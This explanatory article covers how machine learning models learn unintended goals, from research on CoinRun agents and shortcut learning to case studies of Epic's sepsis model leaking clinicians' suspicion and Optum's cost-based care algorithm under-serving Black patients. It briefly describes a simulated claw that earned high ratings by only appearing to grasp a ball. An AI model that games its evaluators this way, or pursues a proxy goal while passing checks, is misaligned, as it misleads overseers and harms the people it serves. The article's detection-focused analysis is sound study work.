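# Detecting that a deployed model has learned the wrong goal

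## What it means for a model to learn the wrong goal

Training adjusts a machine learning model over many examples until it scores well. The *intended goal* is what the model's makers or users want it to do, such as finding sepsis before doctors do. Because the adjustments depend only on the score, a model sometimes learns a different rule that gives the same answers on the training examples, and nobody can see the difference until conditions change. *Goal misgeneralization* is one form of this, in which the model stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that training did not distinguish from the intended one.

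The standard demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play it using reinforcement learning, in which a score, called the reward, makes some actions more likely than others. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The levels otherwise varied a great deal, so the agent had to become good at the game rather than memorise a route. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

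The agent might have learned to head for the end wall or simply to move right. To find out which, the team made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. But the component that estimates how promising each position is gave its highest value just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though both were trained on it.

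Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and added an invisible coin. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had collected coins only by bumping into them.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more reliably. But to use this fix, someone has to know beforehand that the coin can move. These were also laboratory agents playing a game, not deployed models.

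### Four faults that look alike

A user can see that a model is misbehaving but not why. At least four different faults could be the cause, and they require different repairs.

| Fault | What went wrong | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy target | The makers trained on a measurable quantity in place of the thing that matters | The model still scores well on that quantity while failing at the real task |
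| Goal misgeneralization | The training score was sound, but a different goal earned it equally well | Skilled, orderly behaviour toward something else, with a falling score |
| Shortcut | A feature predicted the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task | The output changes when someone adds or removes the feature |
| Loss of skill | The data in use differ from the training data (*distribution shift*), and the model cannot cope | Errors with no evident aim |

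Shah and colleagues at DeepMind produced both goal misgeneralization and loss of skill in a single agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, and in training a partner bot often showed it the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it misgeneralized its goal: it followed the partner and accumulated penalties, even though its input included those penalties. An agent acting at random would have scored near zero, so competence made the outcome worse. Competence also makes this kind of fault harder to spot than loss of skill, because a stuck agent is plainly broken.

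If the target is a proxy, the problem starts before training. For example, a care-management algorithm used in American hospitals predicted cost instead of illness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that people rated on whether it had grabbed a ball. The claw got high ratings by moving between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to grasp it. Langosco and colleagues distinguish bad targets from misgeneralization by checking the model's score on the measure used in training, which stays high if the target was bad and is low if the model misgeneralized. This test works only if the model's makers can still compute that measure once the model is in use, and often they cannot.

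Even with good information, it can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal or was trained on ratings that favoured the wrong behaviour. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022 after tuning it on human ratings, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization, because if nearly all the tuning questions were innocent, "give an informative answer" would have earned the same ratings as "give an informative answer unless it does harm". But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have favoured the bad answer. One of the researchers behind InstructGPT guessed that raters had disagreed with each other on such questions. Shah and colleagues did not settle on an explanation.

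A model that relies on a shortcut, which is a misleading feature of the data, can develop goal misgeneralization. For example, a research model for chest X-rays picked up markers of the hospital where the image came from. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two cases. In some datasets, the misleading feature carries real information about the answer, so the best-scoring model has to use it, and every retraining will bring the fault back. In others, several rules fit the data equally well, and the random numbers at the start of training help determine which one the model learns. Retraining may then remove the fault or replace it with another.

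### Can a classifier have a goal?

Shah and colleagues define a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view that behaviour as performing the corresponding task well there. The model need not represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to reach it. They meant the definition to cover models such as image classifiers, which it seems odd to describe as pursuing anything.

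In the behavioural sense, a model has learned the wrong goal when its outputs in new conditions fit some other task we can name better than the intended one. For example, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow, so it was a poor wolf detector but a very good snow detector.

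Shah and colleagues require that the other task be non-trivial and that the model score close to the best possible on it. Without this condition the definition could be empty, because any system fits the goal of doing whatever it does. They also require that the model be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would bring the ability out. The snow detector meets this second condition only loosely (the capability they list for it is "image feature detection"), and Langosco and colleagues concede that failures of goal and of skill are hard to separate outside reinforcement learning. For classifiers, then, "wrong goal" is partly a convenient way to describe reliance on a shortcut.

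The phrase "learned the wrong goal" has firmer support for agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch an object of a given colour and shape from a small maze, then offered them pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. They fitted one score per object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Training had not required this consistency. Preferences from a first round of training also persisted after a second round with a different target. The mazes were only eight squares by eight, so the results show that coherent unintended goals can arise but are weak evidence of how often they do in large systems.

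Ngo and colleagues use "internally-represented goals" in a stronger sense, to mean that a system consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The behavioural sense does not require this, and there is good reason not to assume it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. The paper recommends against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result.

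### Why ordinary tests miss the fault

Developers usually hold back a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and score it on the held-back part. Suppose the developers intended the model to learn rule *f*, but it learned rule *g*. If *f* and *g give the same output for every held-back case, any score computed from those outputs is the same for both. More data helps only if it includes a case where the two rules give different outputs.

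In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. It did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures that broke the layout, because it had learned to classify by position.

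Models with similar test scores can behave very differently on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. BERT is far behind current models, but the finding concerns a limitation of the ordinary test, which did not reveal these differences.

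D'Amour and colleagues found a milder version in medicine. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the final training stage. The copies differed more from each other on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The unfamiliar set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but their statistical check suggests that the smaller sample does not easily explain the gap. The ten copies were experimental, although the underlying model was meant for clinics.

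Better *labels*, the recorded answers that developers use to train or check a model, also do not settle which goal the model has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would say about it. The two policies give different answers only on code that fools the engineer.

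*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that including a few training situations that separate the intended goal from a wrong one may not be enough. Suppose a share α of training situations separates the two goals, and rewards run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing in the remaining situations and at most 1 in each separating one, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training may stop at any average within ε of the best, it may stop with this agent whenever α is no larger than ε. With one separating situation in a thousand, having entirely the wrong goal lowers the average reward by at most 0.001.

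The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible, but it did occur in the team's experiments. Standard training kept producing wrong-goal agents until about 10% of levels separated the goals in two of their games, and about 1% in the third. Together with the 2% that worked in CoinRun, these results suggest that no percentage is generally safe. A method that selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result needed fewer levels that separated the goals, but it still failed in some cases.

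Scale adds to the problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that test sets for language models hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a service that handles a billion queries a day would produce it about 10,000 times daily.

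One way to deal with unrealistic test questions is to test on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses *deployment simulation*, which puts a new model into representative past conversations before release and estimates how often it misbehaves. However, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such direct estimates have limited resolution once a behaviour is rare enough.

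### The arithmetic of discovery

Some wrong goals will therefore get through to release, and the question becomes how fast anyone finds them. A rough estimate needs three numbers:

visible errors per day = cases per day × share on which the two rules disagree × share of those that anyone checks

A model that handles 10,000 cases a day and departs from the intended rule on 1% of them makes 100 errors a day. If staff check 2% of the cases, they see two of those errors a day on average. If nobody checks, the model makes 36,500 errors in a year and none are recorded.

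Two such errors a day are hard to notice because they aren't labeled with their cause. Suppose staff check 2% of all cases, which is 200 a day, and the model also makes ordinary mistakes on 5% of cases. Staff then see about twelve errors a day instead of ten. The daily count of ordinary mistakes varies by about three either way, so staff would need roughly ten days of careful records to detect the extra two, even if they already knew the normal count.

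The last factor in the formula is the easiest to overestimate, because a check counts only if it can reveal the disagreement. Staff who review only a model's alerts will never see the cases it wrongly passed over. Comparing a cost-predicting algorithm's output with actual costs will only confirm that it predicts cost. In the code example, an engineer who checks the agent's verdicts against their own opinion will miss the cases where both are wrong. In all three examples, the effective share is zero no matter how many checks people make.

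The share of disagreement can also change. It may be near zero in the training data and then jump when a hospital buys new scanners or users start asking a different kind of question. If it rises from 1% to 10%, the two visible errors become twenty. A sudden change may therefore be noticed sooner than a small, steady fault present from the start.

### Measures of accuracy and of delay

Medical studies mostly report three measures. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags. *Positive predictive value* is the share of the model's alerts that are true cases.

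Suppose a model scores six patients, two of whom are ill. It gives the ill patients 0.9 and 0.4, and the healthy ones 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the eight possible pairs of an ill patient and a healthy one, the ill patient has the higher score in six, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the hospital sets the alarm to sound above 0.5, it sounds for three patients, one of whom is ill. Sensitivity is 50%, because the alarm sounds for one of the two ill patients, and positive predictive value is 33%, because one of the three alarms is for an ill patient. Changing the alarm threshold can change both of those figures, but not the AUROC.

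All three measures compare the model's predictions with labels. If the label is a proxy target, they show how well the model predicts the proxy. If the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, a shortcut will work on both groups. A model can therefore have a high AUROC before release and still have any of the four faults.

*Detection lag* has three parts: the time from release to the first recorded sign, from that sign to a known cause, and from the known cause to a fix or withdrawal. Suppose a hospital starts using a model on 1 January. A nurse reports odd alerts on 1 March, an analyst traces them to a faulty input on 10 April, and the hospital turns the model off on 20 April. The three parts last 59, 40 and 10 days, for a total of 109.

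The first part depends largely on the number of visible errors, although an error that somebody notices but dismisses does not count as a recorded sign. The second depends on whether anyone thinks to set up a case where the suspected rule and the intended one give different answers, as Langosco and colleagues did with their permeable wall. The third, when the cause is already known, depends on how hard the repair is and how willing the owner is to switch the model off in the meantime.

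## A sepsis model that predicted what doctors already suspected

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early sepsis is easy to confuse with other illnesses, and doctors can often be certain of it only in hindsight.

Epic Systems makes the electronic health record that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which was meant to find sepsis before doctors did. The model reads a patient's record about every 15 minutes and produces a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert. Hundreds of hospitals deployed the model.

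### What the model learned from

Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model is a penalized logistic regression, one of the simpler methods in machine learning. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

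z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a fact from the patient's record, such as temperature or whether anyone has ordered a certain drug. Each b is a weight, and training adjusts the weights to best reproduce the labels. The penalty increases with the size of the weights, so training gives an input a large weight only if that improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Epic's inputs covered demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications, including antibiotics.

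To train the model, Epic labelled a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. But clinicians miss some cases, and billing habits differ between hospitals and departments.

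### How a suspicion gets into the record

*Label leakage* means that a model's inputs already contain the answer it is supposed to predict. In this case the answer gets in through the doctor's orders. Consider an invented patient:

- At 08:00 the patient arrives with a cough, and the model's score is 3.
- At 10:00 a doctor finds the patient confused, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture (a test for bacteria) and a lactate measurement (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen).
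- At 10:40 the doctor orders antibiotics.
- At 10:45 the model reads the record again, finds all three orders, and raises the score to 8. Staff get an alert.
- At 11:30 test results come back, and the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

In an ordinary evaluation, an alert counts as a success if it comes before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. This alert came 45 minutes before, but the doctor had recognized the sepsis 45 minutes before the alert.

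An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics for 45 of those 50, and for 95 of the other 950 to treat ordinary infections. Fever occurs in 30 of the 50 and in 190 of the 950. A patient with an antibiotic order has a 32% chance of sepsis (45 out of 140), and a patient with a fever has a 14% chance (30 out of 220). In an unpenalized model with only one input, the weight would be about 4.4 for the order and about 1.8 for fever. The order is the better predictor because it records a doctor's conclusion after looking at the fever, the pulse and the patient.

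The same weight lowers a patient's score before the doctor has ordered antibiotics, which is when a warning would be useful. It does so because, in this example, only 5 of the 860 patients without an order (0.6%) have sepsis.

When developers date the onset of sepsis to the clinician's intervention, the doctor's suspicion still leaks into the model's inputs, even if they discard everything recorded after that moment, because doctors seldom place all their orders at once. If a doctor orders a lactate test an hour before antibiotics and the onset is dated to the antibiotics, the test order remains in the data the model uses.

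Of the four faults, this is mainly a proxy target. The model was trained to predict sepsis that had been recognised and billed, rather than all sepsis, and the leaking inputs made that proxy easy to predict.

### Early signs in Colorado and Michigan

The first published sign came from a mostly favourable study. The Colorado health system UCHealth licensed the model in 2017, apparently ahead of the general release. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the hospitals' existing warning score over 8,206 hospitalizations. One of the researchers worked at Epic. With billing codes as the label, the model had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the older score. The model's score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test. The researchers noted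 that UCHealth's own sepsis programme might already have identified the patients, and that the model did not run in the emergency departments, which could explain some of the delay. They concluded that the model was moderately accurate.

At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, the question came from someone whose job was to ask it. Singh chaired a committee that oversaw the use of machine learning there, and had grown curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools worked. The health system had a licence for Epic's model, but nobody independent of the company had checked its accuracy. Singh and colleagues published the result in June 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. (*External validation* is a test on data from a place that did not supply the training data.)

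The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. It replaced Epic's label with one based on federal surveillance criteria and on diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. By that standard, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8, the model missed 1,709 septic patients (67%) and generated alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. If staff instead re-examined a patient each time the score exceeded 6, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

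The published counts also allow a rough check on whether the model followed the doctors. Of the 843 septic patients it flagged, 660 had received antibiotics by three hours after onset and 183 had not. Of the 1,709 it missed, about 60%, or roughly 1,025, had also received them by then. The model therefore flagged about 39% of the septic patients whom doctors treated promptly and about 21% of the rest, the group with whom doctors most needed help. This does not establish that the model was relying on the doctors' orders, because obvious sepsis is easier for both doctors and the model to detect.

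The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 could have come from either unfamiliar patients or a different definition of sepsis, because the Michigan team had changed both the hospital and the label. Singh favoured the second explanation and said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. A 2023 study by Cull and colleagues at another health system supports this explanation. It measured the model against diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's own range. When a model keeps its score on the original measure in a new hospital but scores worse on a clinical one, this suggests that its target was a proxy.

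### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021). The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It said that doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, and that each hospital has to tune the setting. The company added that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and that in real use it would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A spokesperson cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

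The point about tuning is a fair response to the alerts on 18% of patients, but not to the AUROC, which is the same at every threshold. It also weakens the point about the 183 patients, because the model caught them at the threshold that Epic called too low, and a higher threshold would have caught the same number or fewer.

### Scoring the model before the doctors act

If the model had learned to recognise doctors' suspicion of sepsis, its accuracy should fall sharply when the evaluation leaves out everything that happens after a doctor becomes suspicious. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues ran this test in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

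Patient records don't directly show when a clinician first suspected sepsis, so the team took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the point by which a clinician probably suspected it. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. A lactate test was the first such order in nearly half of all cases.

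The team then took each patient's highest score before a cut-off point, because that score determines whether an alert ever sounds. They repeated the calculation with three different cut-offs:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
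| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The results in the top row look excellent, but they count it as a success when the model recognises patients who already have sepsis and are already in treatment. The middle row reproduces the 2021 result almost exactly. In the bottom row, which tests the model on the task it was sold for, it ranks patients no better than chance. It flagged one septic patient in five, and 95% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis during their stay.

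Kamran and colleagues also applied the cut-off to one kind of order at a time. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when they counted only scores from before the blood culture. It hardly changed, to 0.61, when they counted only scores from before the order for fluids. Doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so one would expect this pattern from a model that picks up their suspicion. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, though. Fewer than a third of the sepsis patients had an order for fluids, and the typical order came four minutes after the patient met the criteria, so the fluids cut-off removed few scores beyond those already removed by the cut-off in the middle row.

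### Less suspicion or just less data?

One objection to the test is that any model might do badly on it, because cutting the record off before treatment removes hours of ordinary information along with the doctor's suspicion. The typical septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the criteria were met.

Kamran and colleagues tried two ways of separating the effects. First, they sorted the septic patients into five groups by how many orders were on record when treatment began, and compared the model's performance at the two cut-offs within each group. The model did worse before treatment in all five groups. The gap was narrower for patients with more orders, so the amount of data seems to matter, but it did not explain the whole difference.

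Second, they built a baseline model, also a penalized logistic regression, that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits. Its inputs did not include doctors' orders, so moving the cut-off could not remove that information. Before the sepsis criteria were met, the baseline scored 0.60, nearly as high as Epic's 0.62. Before treatment, it scored 0.51.

The baseline's AUROC fell by 0.09, a rough measure of how much harder prediction becomes with earlier and thinner data. Epic's model fell by 0.15. If so, the remaining 0.06 reflects the model's dependence on what clinicians do, and the larger share of its decline is unrelated to leakage. This split is only approximate, because AUROC differences do not divide so neatly and nursing scores may also reflect some human concern. The team attributed the decline to both causes.

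The study therefore leaves little doubt that at Michigan the model gave doctors no warning they did not already have, but it gives only moderate evidence that the orders were part of the reason. This explanation is more believable because antibiotics are known to be among the model's inputs. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said only that the team suspected some of the data encoded clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally". A more direct test would delete only the antibiotic order from a record and measure how far the score dropped.

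### An alert can help even when the doctor already knows

The best evidence in the model's favour comes from MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial there that randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care with or without the model between August and December 2019. In the group with the model, its alert flagged the patient's record and notified the emergency department's pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. Overall use of antibiotics and fluids did not differ between the groups.

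This study was a randomized comparison of patient outcomes, which the accuracy studies cannot provide. Yasir Tarabichi, who led it, argued in MetroHealth's announcement that studies of the score in isolation do not reflect how hospitals would use it.

The result is compatible with the Michigan findings. The trial measured the time until the patient received the drug. After a doctor suspects sepsis, someone still has to write the order, prepare the dose and give it. Alerting a pharmacist could speed up those steps even if the doctor already suspected sepsis. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist's notification together, so it cannot show how much the prediction itself contributed. It was also small and confined to one emergency department. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics with the same model.

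The first version performed poorly in the emergency departments of Harris Health, a public system in Houston that switched it on in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan study. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters from the following year. The alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within its intended six-hour window. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half the alerts came after onset, and the median warning was zero minutes.

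The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals in a single network. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a 2023 research letter on nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The letter suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. Reliance on doctors' orders could produce the same pattern, since very sick patients receive antibiotics and blood tests for many reasons, but the letter did not test this.

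### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in November 2022, which TechTarget, a technology news site, described as a response to critical evaluations. The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Its label is based on Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Sepsis-3 is an international definition that combines a suspected infection with a measured decline in organ function.

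In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (February 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had switched to the new version, including Michigan and MetroHealth. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value ranged from 0.13 to 0.26, so most alerts were still false. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

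The team also repeated the before-treatment test, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Michigan, where the first version had fallen from 0.62 to 0.47, the second fell from 0.82 to 0.80. The two studies used different definitions of sepsis and different patients, so these figures are not directly comparable. But Wong and colleagues also kept the first version running silently, and on the same patients it scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version scored higher at every site, both before the sepsis criteria were met and before clinicians acted, which is good evidence that the redesign reduced the original fault.

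The new version's alerts were live, which could have biased these results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 counts those orders as evidence of infection, so a false alarm could become more likely to count as correct. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch, which is reassuring. A silent trial avoids the problem because no one sees the scores. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran a locally trained copy across 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, and it did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order.

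The model's ranking performance fell to 0.75 when scores from after the first lactate order were excluded. The paper nevertheless concludes that there was no significant decline before clinical recognition. That seems too generous, given how often a lactate test is the first thing a worried doctor orders. But a measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 with the same exclusion, which suggests that the remaining group had a higher share of septic patients. That would make ranking harder for any model, so the drop may partly reflect a harder task as well as the loss of information about doctors' suspicions.

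How the scores are counted matters at least as much. Most of these studies judge a model by each patient's highest score, but staff handle alerts one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, another Boston-area system, also silently but without local retraining. The AUROC was 0.86 when they judged the model by patient. It was 0.62 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. It dropped to 0.53 when they simulated the common practice of muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. The other two studies found much higher figures for single predictions (0.75 to 0.85 within 12 hours in one, 0.84 within eight hours in the other), and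 local retraining may explain part of the difference.

The second version's label is a better proxy for sepsis than the first's, but it has a limitation that none of these tests can reveal. Sepsis-3, as hospitals compute it, requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected does not count as a case. If a model flagged such a patient, the alert would count as a false alarm. The definition may also date the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who considered eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

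### How long it took

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Earliest scores in the Colorado study |
| 2018 | General release of the first version |
| February 2019 | Bennett and colleagues report that the score rises after the first lactate test |
| June 2021 | Michigan study; Singh identifies the label as a likely cause |
| November 2022 | Epic releases the second version |
| February 2024 | Kamran and colleagues measure accuracy before treatment |
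| August 2025 | More than 100 organizations still use the first version |

The first part of the detection lag, from release to the first recorded sign, lasted 2 to 13 months, depending on when in 2018 the model was released, or about 20 months counting from the Colorado data. The second part, from that sign to a known cause, took 28 months if Singh's 2021 explanation is enough, or five years if a known cause requires a test designed to expose it. Suspicion also fell on the inputs, as opposed to the label, as early as September 2021, when the health news site STAT suggested that the model's choice of variables might explain its failures.

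The third part does not fit the simple scheme, because Epic released a replacement 17 months after Singh's explanation and 15 months before anyone published the decisive test. A developer can evidently fix a doubtful label without proof of what the model has learned. But the release did not remove the old model from use, because each hospital had to adopt the new version. The hospitals in the 2026 four-site study first retrained it on their own patients.

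Many hospitals were slow to switch to the second version. Dutta and colleagues report that, by Epic's count, 125 organizations had the first version in May 2025 and 78 had the second. By August, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 organizations had the second version and more than 100 still had the first. Michigan Medicine had paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, but it was using the first version for alerts until it adopted the second in November 2024. Its own researchers had reported more than three years earlier that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

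## A care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Care-management programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so American hospitals and insurers use software to decide who should get it. One widely used product is Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. Its makers chose a label that depended on spending, whereas Epic had trained its sepsis model on one that depended on treatment.

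### How the score works

Wickstrom (2011), in *Predictive Models*, set out the method in a slide presentation for Optum. The software reads a year of insurance claims and looks for about 900 markers, such as a diagnosis or a recent hospital stay. Each marker has a weight, which the developers estimated from about 14 million people. The weights of a patient's markers add up to a score, and the score converts directly into dollars:

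predicted cost next year = sum of weights × about $4,080

For example, a man aged 55 to 64 with severe diabetes and heart failure scores 6.93, or $28,292. His age, sex and illnesses account for only $11,839 of that. The rest comes from a recent hospital stay for diabetes and frequent recent care for heart failure. A man with the same diagnoses who had not received that care would score less than half as much. He might well be less ill, but he might also have had trouble getting to a doctor.

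Even *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which later reported the fault, describes predicting spending as reasonable. Insurance claims record spending well, sicker people generally cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Most of the industry also predicted spending.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), the team found the problem by accident while studying the effects of care programmes. Routine statistical checks showed that Black patients generally had lower scores than equally sick White patients.

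The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm this closely. The team had the claims used to calculate the scores, the scores themselves, and the patients' later costs and medical records. They also knew what the developers had trained the model to predict. They took no money from the company and did not contact it until they had finished the analysis.

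Their main test asked whether Black and White patients with the same score *R* had the same average outcome *Y*:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

The researchers first used illness as the outcome. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This count can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, because a condition appears in the record only after a diagnosis. Test results are less affected by this problem, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores, with higher blood pressure and cholesterol, worse diabetes and kidney function, and more severe anaemia. Using earlier research, the researchers estimated that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

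The gap almost disappeared when the outcome was cost. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year, and care for White patients cost $4,995. The two results are consistent because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several causes, including transport, work, child care, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

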